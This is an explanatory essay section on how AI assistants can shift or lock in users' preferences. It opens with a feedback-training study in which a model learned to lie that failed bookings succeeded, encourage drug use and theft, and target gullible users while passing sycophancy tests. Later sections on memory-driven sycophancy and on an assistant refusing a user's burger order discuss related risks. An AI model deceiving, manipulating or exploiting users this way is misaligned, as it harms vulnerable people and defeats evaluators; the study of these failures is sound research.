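The incentives in these examples are mathematical, so the examples don't show that real training methods would find the harmful policies. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Simulated users gave its answers a thumbs up or down, and the researchers repeatedly retrained it on those ratings until the ratings stopped improving.

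Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal. When its booking tool failed, it told users their tickets were booked, because they couldn't see the error and rated honest reports badly. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the risks, which made them much more likely to go ahead. It also agreed strongly with political opinions, however extreme.

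In a further test, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The researchers wrote these users' background descriptions to suggest that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. An assistant can therefore use the information it needs to personalise good advice to identify users it can exploit.

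Two obvious remedies worked only partly. Adding standard safety examples made little difference, even when they were three quarters of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another language model judged harmful often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and started persuading users not to travel. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed nothing unusual, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model's scores were no worse than before training.

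Most of these results don't show a model changing users' preferences. The users who wanted drugs and the users with extreme opinions had those preferences already, and the false booking changed a belief. The closest case is the advice on trying something harmful, because the model affected what users decided to do, but the researchers describe that setup as unrealistic, since the simulated users enjoyed the harmful choice and then rated the chatbot more highly. The main experiments used horizons of only one or two conversational turns. Training with up to ten was unstable and didn't significantly increase the harm, so the study doesn't test the theorem about long horizons.

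The study is now mainly of historical interest as a test of models, because Llama-3-8B and the Gemma-2 models used to repeat the result are old and small. It still shows that ordinary training can teach a model manipulative strategies when some users reward them. It can't show how often real users would reward them, because every user was simulated.

### Judging answers with hindsight

A user who learns at the airport that she has no ticket will regret the high rating she gave the chatbot. *RLHS* (2025) proposes collecting feedback after evaluators have seen an answer's simulated consequences, so that the feedback no longer depends on predictions the AI may have distorted. The paper argues on theoretical grounds that hindsight generally reduces misalignment and serves users better.

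The argument assumes that the user's underlying preferences stay fixed, which limits how far it applies to Bob. Hindsight corrects the false booking because the traveller wanted a ticket throughout and was wrong only about whether she had one. But if developers asked Bob for his view after a month of conspiracy theories, he would approve of the theories. For a user whose preferences have changed, delayed feedback is equivalent to final reward, the objective under which converting Bob becomes worthwhile soonest.

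Because the consequences are simulated, developers could instead show them to Bob before the system influences him. He would presumably reject the plan. But judging the system by his initial evaluation, even a better-informed one, brings back the risk of lock-in. For example, a young man might reject his own future if he saw a recording of himself at 50, happily discussing pensions.

### Memory that agrees with the user

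An assistant that keeps repeating the opinions recorded in a user's profile back to her can help to keep those opinions fixed, even without any long-term optimisation. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) compares answers given without information about the user with answers based on past interactions or a memory profile. Models tended to agree with users more when they had such information, though this varied between models. They adjusted their answers to a user's political perspective only when they could accurately infer it. Demographic differences between users had no significant effect.

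How an assistant stores information also matters. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested five models with three memory systems and found that the models were more sycophantic when they used a memory system than when they read the earlier conversations directly. The step that extracts memories from a conversation substantially increased the effect. The overgeneralisation described earlier may be one reason, since extraction may record a passing question about a diet as a firm belief in it.

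*PersistBench* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of user profile: those that contain a strong belief, a flattering self-image or a claim to expertise. A model may repeat the belief, confirm the self-image or defer to the supposed expert, even when the user asks an objective question and doesn't press it to agree. But any personal description might make a model more agreeable, so knowledge of the particular user may not be the cause. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a control in which the model sees the profile of a very different person. If agreement rises just as much with that profile, the details of the user's own profile can't be the cause.

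These tests measure models' answers, not users' later opinions, so they are evidence of a mechanism that could cause lock-in but not of lock-in itself. To detect lock-in, researchers would have to follow people who had begun to doubt a belief stored in their profile and compare them with similar people whose assistant had not stored the belief.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises the same concern about whole populations. An assistant that aims to satisfy each user's current preferences doesn't account for changes in the user or in society. If millions of people use assistants that repeat their present values back to them, those values may adapt more slowly to new circumstances. Carroll and colleagues' model covers one user at a time and can't represent people influencing each other, although they suggest extending it to groups.

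### Ratings and regret

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) compares how often real users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with Claude that could have undermined their ability to form accurate beliefs, make their own value judgements or act on their values with the rate across all conversations. Ratings were lower in conversations with markers that a user's value judgements or actions had been distorted. The researchers attribute this to the regret users often expressed in those conversations.

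Training on immediate ratings would miss this kind of regret if it came after the user had given a rating. But the low ratings are partly a result of the method, because conversations in which users complain about having followed the chatbot's advice are both easier to identify as harmful and more likely to get a thumbs down. Users who never noticed the influence, or who came to approve of it as Bob did, made no such complaints. A lack of regret is therefore weak evidence that a system has not changed its users' preferences.

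### Which Alice should the assistant obey?

Whether a change of mind should count depends partly on how it happened. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes, such as a judgement that reflects a better-formed view, from illegitimate ones, such as a judgement made after the person has stopped considering all the information. If Alice has new test results showing that she can eat what she likes, the assistant should order the burger. If she is exhausted after a bad day, the case for ordering it is weaker. She could send the same message either way, so the assistant would have to ask why she changed her mind, and she might not know.

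Parfit discusses a similar conflict in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man wanted above all to be a poet when he was young, and wanted it whether or not he would still want it later, but he no longer does. Most people would say that his old ambition, however strong, gives him no reason to write poems now. On this view, Alice's earlier wish no longer counts once she has really abandoned it, and the assistant should place the order.

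Parfit also describes a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals, who expects to inherit land and plans to give it to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he later begs her to. Parfit suggests that she may see her promise as made to the young man, so that the middle-aged man can't release her from it. Alice's first instruction has the same form. But the nobleman's wife has this reason to refuse him only because he has changed so much that she can regard him as almost a different person. If Alice made her rule in January and wants a burger in March, she is surely still the same person, so she can cancel the rule.

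Parfit's examples give a usable answer when a change in preference is clearly shallow or the old desire is clearly gone. They are less helpful when Alice still wants to be healthy but also wants the burger, the position most people are in when they break a diet.

Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) offers a formula. A person facing a decision should take a weighted average of what her different selves value. With two versions of Alice, the value of an option is

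$$V = w\,u_{\text{earlier}} + (1-w)\,u_{\text{later}}$$

Suppose the earlier Alice values refusing the order at 8 and placing it at 0, while the later Alice values placing it at 6 and refusing at 0. If $w$ is the weight given to the earlier Alice, the assistant should refuse when $8w > 6(1-w)$, or when $w$ is above about 43%. Someone still has to choose $w$ and put both sets of values on one scale. Carroll and colleagues add that if Alice revises the weights at every decision, her plans may become inconsistent. An assistant would also need to know how much weight to give a version of Alice that it had created.

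Other work by Pettigrew is more useful for the second version of the story, where the assistant has talked her out of her worries. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges herself better off afterwards. The soothing passes this test because Alice ends up content. Pettigrew replied in 2022 that a nudge can manipulate people into approving of it, and suggested requiring their approval both before and after. The soothing fails his test because the earlier Alice would have been horrified. Unambiguous desirability extends this idea to long sequences of actions, so it has the same weakness. When Alice's two requests conflict, neither refusing nor ordering has the approval of both versions of her.

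Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people trying to acquire a value they don't yet fully have, such as a student who takes a music class to learn to love classical music. The student can't fully explain why the music is worth loving, because she will understand that only if she succeeds. Carroll and colleagues group Callard with philosophers who see no rational basis for decisions that change the self, but her main argument is that the gradual effort to acquire a value can be rational even though no single decision explains it.

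If Alice is trying to become someone who enjoys eating well, eating the burger may be a lapse in a project she still has, and a good assistant would help her continue it. If she made the rule only to satisfy her doctor, she may have no such project. Callard's account explains why the two cases differ, and why contentment that comes from being soothed isn't an achievement of Alice's. It doesn't establish that an assistant may refuse an adult's order, even one who is aspiring to something better.

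*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, proposes that AI systems should follow standards that suit their social role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on, instead of trying to satisfy any one person's preferences. Under such standards, a general assistant might have to remind Alice of her rule once and then place the order. A service that people join to control their eating might have to refuse until the next day.

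This comes closest to a rule that a developer could use, because the assistant doesn't have to discover which of Alice's preferences are the real ones. But AI assistants are new, and people haven't agreed on standards for them as they have for doctors and lawyers. Companies that profit from food orders would also want a say in the negotiations. And Alice's preferences still matter, since she chose the assistant and could switch to one that allows burgers.

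An assistant could avoid much of the difficulty by asking Alice, on the day she makes her rule, what it should do if she later wants to cancel it. She might choose a reminder, a day's delay or a refusal that ends after three months. Her earlier choice would then affect how she can change her mind, without preventing her from doing so. Carroll and colleagues' model can express such preferences only indirectly, and they suggest letting reward functions evaluate the change from one cognitive state to another. Agreeing on a procedure wouldn't protect Alice in the second version of the story, though, because an assistant that had already soothed away her worries could follow every step and still get her consent.
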